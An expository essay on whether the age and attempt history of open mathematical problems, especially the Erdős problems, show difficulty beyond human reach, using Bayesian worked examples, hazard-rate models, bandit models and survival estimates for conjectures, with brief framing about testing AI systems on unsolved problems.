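# The age and attempt history of open mathematical problems as evidence of difficulty

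## Why unsolved problems are used to mark difficulty beyond human reach

An open problem is a precisely stated question for which nobody knows a proof, a disproof or an answer. People commonly judge how hard such a problem is by its age, meaning the years since someone first wrote it down, and its attempt history, meaning who has tried it, how hard, by which methods and with what partial results. A problem that the best people in its field have failed to solve for eighty years looks harder than one posed last spring. People can easily go on to think that the older problem may be too hard for any human to solve. Researchers who study AI systems have recently gained a practical reason to ask whether that inference is sound.

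### A test that needs problems nobody can solve

Developers train AI systems largely on tasks where a person can tell whether the answer is right, but they also want the systems to do well on tasks where no person can. Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a system trained on easy problems with reliable labels does on harder ones. *DART* (2026), a paper on training neural networks to learn algorithms, credits Sun and colleagues with the basic question of how a model that learns only from human-labelled data could solve problems harder than any it has seen, or do better than people.

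Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a plan to have AI agents do the research meant to keep later AI systems safe, where human judgement of the results is often systematically wrong. One remedy they discuss is to train the agents on tasks that are easier to supervise and to rely on the training carrying over. Somebody then has to predict how well it carries over, because nobody can measure performance directly on the tasks that matter.

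An experimenter could make some progress on this by finding a field where performance on the hardest problems can be measured, then training a system on problems people can solve and testing it on problems they cannot. Published experiments mostly stop well short of that, testing systems on problems whose answers are already known. In *DART*, harder problems are larger or sparser ones, such as a maze with a longer way out or a Sudoku with half its cells blank instead of 30%. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that studies disagree even about modest increases in difficulty. Some find that training on easy data works almost as well as training on hard data when the test is hard, while others find a clear advantage for hard data. The paper also criticizes many of these studies for using only a coarse split into easy and hard, or very simple tasks such as multiplying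 digits.

Difficulty beyond human reach is hard to measure because test designers usually grade a question by who gets it right. In the simplest version of item response theory, the standard statistical method for this, a person of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)), and the designer picks the b that best fits the results. This gives a finite b when some people succeed and others fail, but when nobody succeeds, a larger b always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit. The method therefore can't distinguish a problem slightly too hard for the best living mathematician from one that would need another thousand years of mathematics, since the human solve rate for both is zero. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* instead computes difficulty from the behaviour of AI models. That can separate such problems if some model solves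 some of them, but it ranks them by their difficulty for models and doesn't show where human ability ends.

The human ceiling is the hardest level of problem that humans can solve, which may be higher than the hardest they have solved so far. A researcher who wants test problems above this ceiling needs a sign of difficulty other than a solve rate, and the most readily available one is that nobody has solved the problem.

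In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test for language models on this basis. They started from about three million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and reasoned that unsolved questions are often difficult because no known solution exists. Their first filter was a simple check of age and attempt history. It kept questions that were at least two years old, had no answers, and had drawn enough views and votes by the standards of their site. A language model then estimated how likely an expert in the field would be to solve each of the 33,916 remaining questions, and the estimates averaged 77.8%. The average fell to 32.2% after a further filter discarded questions that looked too easy or badly posed. These figures are a model's guesses, not measurements of experts. If they are roughly right, a suitable expert could have answered most of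 the questions that passed the first filter.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) give two reasons for testing AI systems on open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, which presents a benchmark of 68 of them. The literature contains no complete solution for a model to have memorised, and solving one would be direct evidence that an AI system can extend a field of research. Both reasons would hold even if a good mathematician could solve all 68 in a month. A study of easy-to-hard generalization past the human ceiling also needs the problems to be beyond human reach.

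### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls an open problem hard may mean that no human has solved it, that no human could solve it, or that any solver, human or not, would need great effort. One of these claims can easily be true when another is false.

No truly open problem has a recorded human solution, and that includes problems posed this morning and problems nobody has ever studied.

The claim that no human could solve a problem is vague until one specifies which humans, with how much time and which tools. The claim that nobody will ever solve it is close to impossible to establish. An experimenter probably wants the more modest claim that nobody now working could solve it in a few years with existing methods. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a conjecture might also be independent of the axioms, so that neither it nor its negation has a proof. Such a problem is beyond every machine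 as well as every person, so it can't be used to distinguish a strong solver from a weak one.

How much effort a problem takes depends on what the solver already knows. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a contributor to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), counts a problem as difficult when "the standard bag of tricks in the relevant area does not suffice". He adds that he may find a problem hard only because he doesn't know the tricks of its area, in which case a specialist would find it easy and a language model might too. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small tweak of existing methods that people had missed. Such a problem would have been within human reach throughout the decades it stayed unsolved, and easy for anyone who happened to look in the right place.

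A problem's age and attempt history bear directly only on whether anyone has solved it. Age is the number of years it has gone unsolved, and attempt history is a list of people who tried and failed. Neither measures how far away a solution is or what people who have not yet tried could do. A single human proof would refute the claim that no human could solve the problem, but no number of failures can prove that claim. A proof by an AI system would not logically refute it, but the claim would look much weaker if mathematicians then read the proof and found only familiar methods. Inferring either of the stronger claims from the record requires an argument about why people failed.

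### The Erdős problems

Much of the recent evidence comes from one collection, the problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who published more than 1,500 papers. He posed them in his papers and in letters to colleagues. Most concern number theory, combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging) and graph theory (the study of networks of points and links). He often offered prizes from his own money, ranging from $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for problems he thought important or difficult.

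The English mathematician Thomas Bloom had trouble keeping track of which Erdős problems were solved and which were merely forgotten. In early 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he began a list for his own use. He put a couple of hundred problems online, half expecting that nobody else would look at them. (Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who wrote about the problems for the collection by Bubeck and colleagues, date the site to early 2024.) Bloom also hoped that modern techniques would solve many of the more obscure problems and leave a core of hard ones, "which can serve to demonstrate the limits of our knowledge". This treats a problem's survival as evidence of its difficulty, which is justified only if people have actually tried to solve it.

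None of the problems was chosen because people had tried to solve it. Bloom writes in the site's FAQ that he wants the interesting ones, by a "personal and subjective" standard. He includes any problem that Erdős put on a published list or offered money for, and usually leaves out a passing "can this be improved?" at the end of a technical lemma. Some of the problems are other people's questions that Erdős liked and repeated.

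The collection keeps changing. Sawhney and Sellke counted 685 open problems out of 1,105 on 31 October 2025. By the following September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave 652 out of 1,217, and a 17 October 2026 snapshot on the website *Erdős problems in the AI era* shows 645 out of 1,221. The open share fell from 62% to 53% in a year, but this drop doesn't measure new mathematics, because Bloom was adding problems throughout and some status changes recorded the discovery of an old solution.

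The label "solved" covers proofs, disproofs and other answers, such as an estimate where the question asked for a quantity. "Open" also covers more than one label. Huschenbeth (2026), in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, an online discussion of how to count open problems, notes that the site colours three labels as open: plain "open", "verifiable" (a finite example would prove the statement) and "falsifiable" (a finite counterexample would refute it). The database also has rarer labels, including "decidable", where only a finite computation remains, and "independent".

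None of these labels records whether anyone has worked on the problem. Sawhney and Sellke remark that "open" in practice roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. A failed search is much weaker evidence of difficulty than a failed attempt at a proof. Bloom himself warns visitors not to assume that an "unsolved" problem is unsolved. The label is therefore imperfect evidence that no human has solved the problem, and hardly any evidence that people have tried. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says that many Erdős problems never attracted much attention and proved easy once somebody made a modest effort.

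### Formal proof

A test made of open problems has no answer key. Nie and colleagues used language models to screen candidate answers, and they concede that such screening is often wrong. Mathematics has a better check in the formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can verify each step. The author states the theorem in Lean, builds the argument from a library of formally proved results, and submits both to a small program called the kernel, which accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules and a short list of axioms. A reader who trusts the kernel need not trust the author or even follow the argument, but someone must still confirm that the Lean statement matches the intended question. Writing a formal proof can also take enormous labour. Epoch AI reports that one 18-page proof by an AI system became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because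 it relied on a deep theorem that was missing from the library.

Mathematics is attractive for experiments on tasks beyond human ability because its results can be formally proved. Bowkis and colleagues class proving a theorem as a "crisp" task, one with a clear test of success. People could therefore check a proof that no human could have found. Most of the safety research that worries Bowkis and colleagues lacks such a test, so good results on theorems would not show how an AI system behaves when doing that research.

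### The case for the inference

Erdős argued cautiously that a problem's age can be evidence of its difficulty. *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, a website that continues a 1998 survey of his problems by Fan Chung and Ron Graham, reproduces a passage in which he divides innocent-looking problems into marshmallows, which give a moment's enjoyment, and acorns, which need deep new insights and grow into something large. He could not guarantee that his favourites were acorns, but many of them had thwarted the best mathematicians for decades, and he thought this "may indicate that new ideas will be needed".

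A defender of the stronger conclusion, that an old and much-tried problem is beyond human reach, could argue from the problems that specialists know and care about. These problems are easy to state and a solution would make a career, so neither misunderstanding nor lack of motive explains the failures. Competent people try the standard methods first, and when a new method appears, someone soon applies it to the famous problems. After fifty years, the easy approaches have been exhausted, and each further failure makes it less likely that any successful approach is within human reach. The conclusion is only probable, so an occasional unexpected solution does not overturn it.

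This is a reasonable argument, and Adamczewski and Bloom rely on a milder form of it. Most of their 68 problems have received a lot of attention in the past few decades, so they expect that a solution would "with high probability" contain important new ideas, though they grant that some problems may have simple solutions. Like Erdős, they infer only a need for new ideas. People do have new ideas, so it takes a further argument to show that a given problem needs ideas no person would have.

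Even the milder form needs two facts about the past. One is that people with the relevant expertise made serious attempts, meaning sustained work, whether published or not. A problem's age is poor evidence of this. Adamczewski and Bloom say that the effort already spent on the Erdős problems varies hugely, and that many of those solved by AI were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website revived them. The published record can also understate the effort, because people seldom publish their failures.

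Treating repeated failures as evidence of difficulty also assumes that the failures were independent. Suppose a problem is within human reach and each serious attempt has a one in ten chance of solving it. Thirty independent attempts would all fail only about 4% of the time, so thirty failures would be good grounds for thinking the problem harder than supposed. But if the thirty people had the same training and tried the same method, they would succeed or fail more or less together. The chance that all of them fail would stay near 90%, and thirty failures would be little more evidence of difficulty than one. Mathematicians learn from the same textbooks, build on one another's partial results and often agree about which answer to expect. Quanta Magazine reports that they generally believed Erdős's conjecture about the unit distance problem, which he posed in 1946. An AI system disproved the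 conjecture in May 2026 with a counterexample.

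## What elapsed time and failed attempts imply in theory

A failed attempt is evidence that a problem is hard only if the attempt would have been more likely to succeed on an easy problem. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. For a problem that is either easy or hard,

P(hard | failures) = P(hard) × P(failures | hard) / [P(hard) × P(failures | hard) + P(easy) × P(failures | easy)]

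The vertical bar means "given". P(hard) on the right is the prior, the probability assigned to "hard" before anyone looks at the record. P(failures | hard) is the chance of seeing that record if the problem is hard.

### One failure and twenty

Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that each serious attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 if it is easy and 0.002 if it is hard. These numbers are invented, but they show how the rule works. One attempt fails with probability 0.8 on an easy problem and 0.998 on a hard one, so after one failure

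P(hard) = (0.5 × 0.998) / (0.5 × 0.998 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.499 / 0.899 ≈ 56%

The probability has barely moved from 50%, because most single attempts on easy problems fail too.

If twenty attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the single chance multiplied by itself twenty times. That is 0.8^20 ≈ 0.0115 for an easy problem and 0.998^20 ≈ 0.9608 for a hard one. The priors are equal, so they cancel:

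P(hard) = 0.9608 / (0.9608 + 0.0115) ≈ 99%

Each failure multiplies the odds of "hard" against "easy" by 0.998/0.8, or about 1.25, and twenty failures multiply them by about 83. The same factor applies to any prior. If only one problem in a hundred is hard, twenty failures raise the odds from 1:99 to about 83:99, which makes the probability of "hard" only 46%.

Even the 99% probability does not show that the problem is beyond human reach. In this example, each attempt on a "hard" problem has a 1 in 500 chance of success. Suppose instead that the problem is either hard or impossible for humans to solve, again with equal priors. Twenty attempts would all fail with certainty if it were impossible, and with probability 0.9608 if it were hard. Twenty failures therefore raise the probability of "impossible" only from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.9608), or 51%. Raising it to 99% would take about 2,300 independent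 failures. A few dozen failed attempts can therefore distinguish hard problems from easy ones, but they are almost no evidence that a hard problem is beyond human reach.

### Attempts that overlap

All of this assumes independent attempts. When people share methods, a useful correction is the effective number of attempts, meaning the number of independent attempts that would carry as much evidence as the actual, overlapping ones. If twenty attempts count as four, the chance that all fail is 0.8^4 = 0.4096 for an easy problem and 0.998^4 ≈ 0.9920 for a hard one, and

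P(hard) = 0.9920 / (0.9920 + 0.4096) ≈ 71%

A similar idea appears in statistics. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied sources that estimate the same quantity with related errors. They found that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that dependence can make the value of each additional source fall very rapidly.

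Even a modest correlation between errors can greatly reduce the value of additional estimates. Suppose n estimates are equally precise and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Averaging them is then as good as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With n = 20, a correlation of only 0.21 reduces the effective number to about four. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at that correlation a million estimates are worth fewer than five independent ones. The formula is only a rough guide here, because an attempt at a proof succeeds or fails and does not produce an estimate. Anyone applying it to mathematicians would also have to guess ρ.

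The economist Wu models the overlap more directly in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026). In the model, a solver thinks up approaches and divides effort among them. Each approach is valid with probability ν and otherwise flawed, and the solver can't tell which. A flawed approach never succeeds, while a valid one succeeds at a rate λ_E per unit of effort if the problem is easy and at a lower rate λ_H if it is hard. A failure can therefore be due to either a flawed approach or a hard problem.

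If the problem is easy, the chance that K units of effort on one approach produce nothing is

S_E(K) = 1 − ν + ν·e^(−λ_E·K)

and S_H(K) is the same expression with λ_H. If N approaches have each had K units of effort and δ is the prior probability of "hard", Bayes' rule gives

P(hard) = δ·S_H(K)^N / [δ·S_H(K)^N + (1 − δ)·S_E(K)^N]

This formula can be used to compare effort spent on one approach with the same total effort spread over many. Let "hard" mean impossible, so that S_H = 1, and set ν = 0.5, λ_E = 1 and δ = 0.5. Twenty units of effort on a single approach give S_E ≈ 0.5, and P(hard) = 1/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 67%. More work on that approach can't raise the figure, since there was always an even chance that the approach was flawed. One unit on each of twenty approaches gives S_E ≈ 0.684 for each, and 0.684^20 ≈ 0.0005, so P(hard) is above 99.9%.

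If hard problems are slow to solve but solvable, Wu shows that endless effort on a fixed set of approaches first raises the belief that the problem is hard, then returns it to the prior. By then any valid approach would have worked, even on a hard problem, so the solver concludes that all of the approaches were flawed, and the failure of a flawed approach is not evidence of difficulty. With ν and δ still at 0.5, λ_E = 2 and λ_H = 1, the belief from a single approach peaks at about 55% and is back to 50.2% after five units of effort. A community that has spent half a century on one line of attack may therefore have learned little about how hard the problem is, even if it has learned a good deal about that approach.

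Wu's model also gives a reason to think a failed method may still work. When a second approach fails, the solver becomes more inclined to think the problem is hard. That difficulty would partly explain why the first approach failed, so the first approach now looks more likely to be valid. The best strategy is then to return to abandoned approaches from time to time, which the solver would never do if the difficulty were known.

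### Attempts that may never have happened

For many problems the record doesn't show whether anyone tried. Suppose there is a 70% chance that nobody did and a 30% chance that twenty people made independent attempts, whatever the difficulty. An untried problem is certain to be open, so

P(open | hard) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9608 ≈ 0.988

P(open | easy) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.0115 ≈ 0.703

P(hard | open) = 0.988 / (0.988 + 0.703) ≈ 58%

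This calculation does not use the problem's age. The answer is 58% whether the problem has been open for eight years or eighty, as long as 70:30 is the right estimate of whether people tried. Age can change that estimate, since an older problem has had longer to attract somebody, but it then affects the answer only through a guess about attention, which evidence about attention could improve.

The survival of the problem also bears on the guess. If twenty people tried, the chance that the problem is still open is (0.9608 + 0.0115)/2 ≈ 0.486, and if nobody tried it is 1. Bayes' rule then puts the probability that people tried at

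0.3 × 0.486 / (0.3 × 0.486 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 17%

So learning that a problem is still open should make one think it more likely to be hard and less likely to have been tried. In this example, the probability that it is hard rises by eight percentage points, and the probability of past attempts falls by thirteen.

### Years and effort

The hazard rate of a problem is its chance per year of being solved, given that it is still open. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) defines the rate for any population, such as people who die, machines that break down or bachelors who marry. If the survival curve p(t) is the share of the population still "alive" at age t, the hazard rate is −(dp/dt)/p(t), the speed at which that share falls divided by the share itself.

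For an open problem the hazard rate has to come from somebody's work. Let each person-year of serious work solve the problem at a rate λ, and let e(t) be the number of people working on it in year t. The hazard rate is then λ·e(t), and the chance that the problem is still open at age t is

S(t) = e^(−λ·E(t))

where the e on the right is the usual mathematical constant and E(t) is the total effort so far, in person-years. Time enters the formula only through E(t). Take an easy problem with λ = 0.2. If nobody touches it for eighty years, E = 0 and it is certain to be open. If five people work on it for two years, E = 10 and the chance that it survives is e^(−2), or 14%. The two-year-old problem that has survived such work gives much better grounds for suspecting difficulty than the eighty-year-old one that nobody touched.

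Years are also an uneven measure of effort when a profession is growing. If the number of mathematicians grows by 2% a year and a constant share of them work on a problem, the second half of a century contains about 73% of the century's effort. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, found this kind of growth a serious obstacle to measuring how long conjectures stay open. Person-years are imperfect too, because a year's work with a computer and a large body of later theorems may be worth several years of work from 1950. In that case, λ has risen and the old failures count for less than the formula suggests.

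### Why the hazard rate falls when no problem gets harder

Consider a large batch of problems that people posed in the same year. Half have a constant hazard rate of 0.1 a year and half have 0.005. At the start the average rate is

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0525, or 5.25% a year

After fifty years the share of fast problems still open is e^(−0.1 × 50) = e^(−5) ≈ 0.0067, and the share of slow ones is e^(−0.005 × 50) = e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.7788. Fast problems therefore make up 0.0067/(0.0067 + 0.7788) ≈ 0.86% of those still open, and the average rate is

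0.0086 × 0.1 + 0.9914 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0058, or about 0.58% a year

| Age in years | Share of the batch still open | Slow problems among those still open | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5.25% |
| 10 | 66% | 72% | 3.15% |
| 20 | 52% | 87% | 1.74% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% | 0.58% |
| 100 | 30% | over 99.9% | 0.50% |

The average chance that an open problem will be solved in a given year falls by a factor of nine over fifty years, even though each problem is as likely to be solved in its fiftieth year as in its first. This is a selection effect. The problems still open are not a random sample of those posed, because the ones with a high chance of being solved each year have mostly been solved already.

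The same effect occurs in machines. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (2000, first published in 1963), Proschan examined air conditioning failures in a fleet of jet aeroplanes. The failure rate appeared to fall with time in the pooled records, but each aeroplane's own records fitted a constant rate. Vaupel and Yashin give the example of released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. The decline need not mean that any individual is reforming, since a mix of people with a high constant risk and people with a low constant risk would also produce it.

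Individual rates can even rise while the average falls. Vaupel and Yashin give the example of a population in which one group's hazard rate rises steadily and a second group is immune. The average rises for a while, then declines as the immune group comes to dominate. In a mathematical version, better tools would make every solvable problem easier each year, but some problems could never be solved. An observer who saw only the decline might conclude that mathematicians were getting worse. Vaupel and Yashin make this point about oil. The biggest and most accessible fields tend to be found first, so discoveries per unit of effort can decline even as geologists become more expert.

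In the table, 99% of the fifty-year-old problems belong to the slow group, but slow problems are not necessarily hard. A problem's hazard rate is λ·e(t), and either factor can make it low. The slow group might consist of problems twenty times as hard as the others, or of equally easy problems with one-twentieth as many people working on them, and the table would be the same in both cases. Age is evidence that people are slow to solve a problem, but we need separate information about effort to know how many of the slow problems are hard.

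### Difficulty as an unknown amount of work

Sorting problems into easy and hard is crude, because difficulty probably varies by many orders of magnitude. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) is about choosing between research projects when nobody knows how hard they are. One of its examples is the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of using two classes, the paper treats a problem's difficulty as a threshold D, the amount of resources that solves it completely, and assumes that any smaller amount produces no solution.

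Someone with no idea even of the order of magnitude of D might spread their belief evenly over its logarithm. D is then as likely to lie between 10 and 100 person-years as between 100 and 1,000. If the lowest plausible value is x and the highest is y,

P(success before spending z) = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Every doubling of the total effort adds the same chance of success, a pattern Cotton-Barratt calls logarithmic returns. He offers this rule as a rough local approximation to a smoother curve of belief.

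Take a range from 1 to 10,000 person-years. The chance of success within the first 100 is log(100)/log(10,000), or 50%. If those 100 person-years fail, the solver cuts off the part of the range below 100 and rescales the rest. The chance that one more person-year will succeed is now

1 / [z × (ln y − ln z)] = 1 / (100 × 4.605) ≈ 0.22%

After 1,000 failed person-years, the chance that the next person-year solves the problem is about 0.04%, a fifth of what it was after 100. But the chance that doubling the total work solves it rises from 15% after 100 person-years to 30% after 1,000, because the model assumes a solution by 10,000.

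A power law avoids the upper limit. Cotton-Barratt credits Fallenstein and Mennen with using one, the Pareto distribution, to model the difficulty of building a general-purpose artificial intelligence. After z units of failed effort, the chance that the next unit succeeds is α/z, where α sets how quickly the distribution thins out. The chance of success before total effort doubles is 1 − 2^(−α), or 29% when α = 0.5, however much effort has already failed. In this model, a long record of failure implies that a lot more work is probably needed, roughly in proportion to the work already done, but never that the work is futile.

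That last feature comes from assuming that the problem can be solved. Cotton-Barratt points out that a Pareto distribution has this assumption built in, and that some problems will turn out to be impossible. Reserving some probability for impossibility repairs the evenly spread version. If "impossible" has a prior of 10% and the remaining 90% is spread evenly across the orders of magnitude from 1 to 10,000 person-years, then after 100 failed person-years half of the 90% is gone, and the probability of "impossible" is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45) ≈ 18%. After 1,000 it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.225) ≈ 31%, so ten times the effort has less than doubled it. It would approach certainty only near 10,000 person-years, and that limit is an assumption made in advance rather than something inferred from the failures.

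In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton-Barratt extends the idea from one problem to a whole field. He found a predecessor in the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady pace while the resources spent on science grow exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, though Cotton-Barratt thinks it doesn't hold at the beginning and end of a field.

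Cotton-Barratt's explanation depends on the order in which people take up problems. If they work on everything in parallel, they solve the easiest problems first and the hard ones remain. But he also considers people who know each problem's value and difficulty, and who start with the problems that offer the most benefit for the effort required. An easy problem that few people care about can then remain unsolved longer than harder ones of greater value. The open problems in such a field would include both very hard problems and dull ones, and their ages would not distinguish the two.

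The use of a logarithm is open to dispute. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that lines of inquiry often seem to differ in promise by many orders of magnitude, but argues that explaining this by low-hanging fruit largely "assumes the conclusion". The same criticism applies to spreading belief evenly over the logarithm of difficulty, because doing so assumes the logarithm from the start. This is a reasonable way to represent ignorance, but the resulting percentages shouldn't be mistaken for measurements.

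### When researchers stop trying

People's reactions to failure also shape the record that later observers read. Economists study these reactions with bandit models, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, in which a player learns about a machine only by playing it. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analysed a version that fits research fairly well.

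Each player divides their effort between a safe option with a known return and a risky one. The risky option is either good for all players, in which case successes arrive at random at a rate λ per unit of effort, or bad for all, in which case they never arrive. Everyone sees everyone else's choices and results. Keller and colleagues mention drug trials and oil exploration as examples. For a mathematician, the risky option might be a famous conjecture and the safe one a steady supply of publishable papers.

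Let p be the probability that the project is feasible, and let K be the total effort per year of all the players together. Over a short time dt, a feasible project produces no success with probability 1 − Kλ·dt, and an infeasible one with probability 1. Bayes' rule gives the new belief as

p·(1 − Kλ·dt) / [1 − p + p·(1 − Kλ·dt)]

which simplifies to a change of

dp = −K·λ·p·(1 − p)·dt

The belief p falls while people work without success and stays constant when no one is working (K = 0). Total effort E without a success multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(−λE), the same factor as in the survival formula for an open problem. A single success raises p to 1.

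The players don't wait for p to reach zero, which it never does. They give up at a cut-off where the hope of success no longer justifies the safe return they forgo. For N players who cooperate, Keller and colleagues derive the cut-off

p* = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs]

where s is the safe return, g is the average return on a good risky option and μ is the rate at which players discount the future divided by λ. Suppose a good project pays five times the safe return, the discount rate is 5% a year and λ = 0.1. A single researcher stops at p* = 1/13, or 7.7%. Starting from even odds, that takes about 25 years of failure. One in thirteen of the projects abandoned at that point is feasible after all.

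In this model, the evidence stops changing once everyone stops working on a conjecture, so one that was dropped in 1970 is exactly as likely to be provable today as it was then.

Having many people interested in a problem may add little to the work done on it. Ten researchers who cooperated would continue until the probability fell to 1/85, after a total of about 44 person-years. But each would rather let the others take the risk and learn from their results. Keller and colleagues show that when all ten act alike in their own interest, they stop at the same belief as a single researcher would. Since belief depends only on total effort, the ten together put in no more than the 25 person-years one would spend alone. Counting the people who knew and cared about a problem can therefore overstate how much work has failed to solve it.

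The match with mathematics is imperfect. Researchers who never hear of an unpublished failure may repeat it, which raises the total effort more than the effective number of attempts. A mathematician may also continue well past the cut-off because they enjoy a hopeless problem or find something else of value along the way.

### A solver with different strengths

The discussion so far has assumed that every attempt draws on the same distribution of ability. Das, Klein and Schmid (2019), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, relax this assumption slightly by having two players explore the same risky option with different technologies, one better than the other. The option is either good for both or bad for both, so the stronger player learns something from the weaker player's failure, though less than from their own.

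Differences between solvers can go further than that, because a problem may be hard for one and easy for another. Return to the first example, with success rates of 0.2 and 0.002 per attempt, and add a second kind of solver, such as an AI system. Suppose that a problem hard for people is also hard for the AI system with probability 70%, and that a problem easy for people is hard for it with probability 30%. Before any attempts, the chance that the problem is hard for the system is 50%. After twenty independent human failures the problem is hard for people with probability 98.8%, and hard for the AI system with probability

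0.988 × 0.7 + 0.012 × 0.3 ≈ 69.5%

No number of further human failures can take this above 70%.

A twenty-first person has a chance of 0.012 × 0.2 + 0.988 × 0.002, or about 0.4%, of solving the problem. The AI system's first attempt has a chance of 0.305 × 0.2 + 0.695 × 0.002, or about 6%, which is fourteen times as high. The AI system needn't be better at mathematics, since both had the same chance of about 10% before anyone had tried the problem.

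The size of the advantage depends on the 70% and 30% figures, which are guesses. Language models learn much of their mathematics from papers people wrote, so they may share many human blind spots. If the figures were 90% and 10%, the system's chance on its first attempt would drop to about 2.4%, which is still more than five times the next person's chance.

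## How long conjectures have stayed open

Several people have tried to estimate from historical records how likely an open conjecture is to be resolved in a given year. Their estimates for well-known conjectures range from about 0.6% to 1%, but the records omit so many problems that these figures are a poor guide to open problems in general.

### P versus NP by 2024

P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In December 2010, New Scientist published a forecast by Arbesman and Courtland based on how long 18 famous mathematical problems had taken to solve. They estimated a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024, but no one had done so by then.

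Hisano and Sornette describe the argument that followed in the magazine's comments. One reader objected that the method looked only at solved problems. This makes waits look too short because it leaves out problems that are still open after two centuries. A later letter to the magazine objected that a single distribution can't cover centuries in which the number of mathematicians and the power of their methods kept growing.

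Hisano and Sornette tried to address the first objection by including open problems. They started with about 160 entries from Wikipedia's list of conjectures and dropped 16 whose dates they could not establish. Mathematicians had solved 60 of the remaining 144 by January 2012, and the other 84 were still open.

The second objection proved harder to meet. The number of new conjectures in the data grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth of the world's population. Growth of this kind distorts the observed waits even if every conjecture has the same prospects. Few of the conjectures on the list date from 1800, so few can have taken 200 years to solve. If f(τ) is the true distribution of waits and a is the growth rate, the observed distribution is proportional to

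e^(−aτ) · f(τ)

With a = 0.02, long waits must become rarer at least as fast as an exponential curve that falls by 2% a year, whatever f is. Hisano and Sornette plotted this curve against their data and found that the open conjectures lay above it. They concluded that many conjectures with medium-length waits were missing from the list. When they removed every wait shorter than 20 years, the solved and the open conjectures both lay close to the curve, apart from the four longest waits.

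To estimate how fast people solve conjectures, they then simulated histories in which the number of new conjectures grew by 2% a year, and looked for a distribution of waiting times that reproduced the real record. A constant hazard rate of 0.01 a year, which means an average wait of 100 years, fit well. So did several other distributions, including a lognormal one, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve.

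The constant rate and the lognormal distribution give very different results for old problems. With Hisano and Sornette's parameters, about 60% of conjectures remain open after 50 years and 37% after 100 under either model. After 500 years, 0.7% remain open under the constant rate and 4.7% under the lognormal distribution. At that age, an open conjecture's chance of being solved in a given year is still 1% under the constant rate but only about 0.35% under the lognormal distribution. Data that fit both curves can't show whether a conjecture becomes less likely to be solved as it ages. Hisano and Sornette concluded that the data were too few and the growth of mathematics too uneven for a meaningful forecast.

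They made one anyway, and put the chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024 at 41%. They give no working, but a constant rate of 0.01 produces the same figure for the first 53 years of a problem's life, from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated P versus NP precisely, to 2024:

1 − e^(−0.01 × 53) ≈ 41%

If they did reach it this way, they overlooked the 41 years that the problem had already been open by 2012. For the remaining twelve years, the same rate gives 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. We can't learn much about the method from one failed forecast, but the failure is less surprising if the probability was 11% than if it was 41% or 50%.

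### Using the problems that are still open

An open conjecture gives only a lower bound on the time from posing to resolution. For one posed in 1950 and still open in 2020, that time is at least 70 years. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving open conjectures out of the data makes waits look too short, and so does treating their years so far as the whole wait.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for survival curves, counts each conjecture only for the years in which somebody could have observed a solution. At every age t_i at which people solved something, let d_i be the number solved and n_i the number that had reached that age unsolved. The estimated share still open at age t is the product, over all such ages up to t, of

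1 − d_i/n_i

In a hypothetical set of five conjectures, three were solved after 10, 40 and 90 years, and two are still open at ages 20 and 60. One of the five was solved at age 10, so the curve estimating the share still open drops to 4/5, or 80%. Three are known to have reached age 40 unsolved, and one of them was solved then, so the curve drops to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. The far end of such a curve can depend on a single conjecture. Here, only one is known to have reached age 90 unsolved, and the curve falls to zero because it was solved at that age.

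*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) applied the estimator to conjectures that AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the estimates closely. The fit left out the last estimate, which was zero at 750 years.

A half-life of 117 years corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.59% a year, while Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1% a year corresponds to a half-life of 69 years. Both studies relied on Wikipedia, so the choice of conjectures and method can evidently change the estimate by a factor of nearly two.

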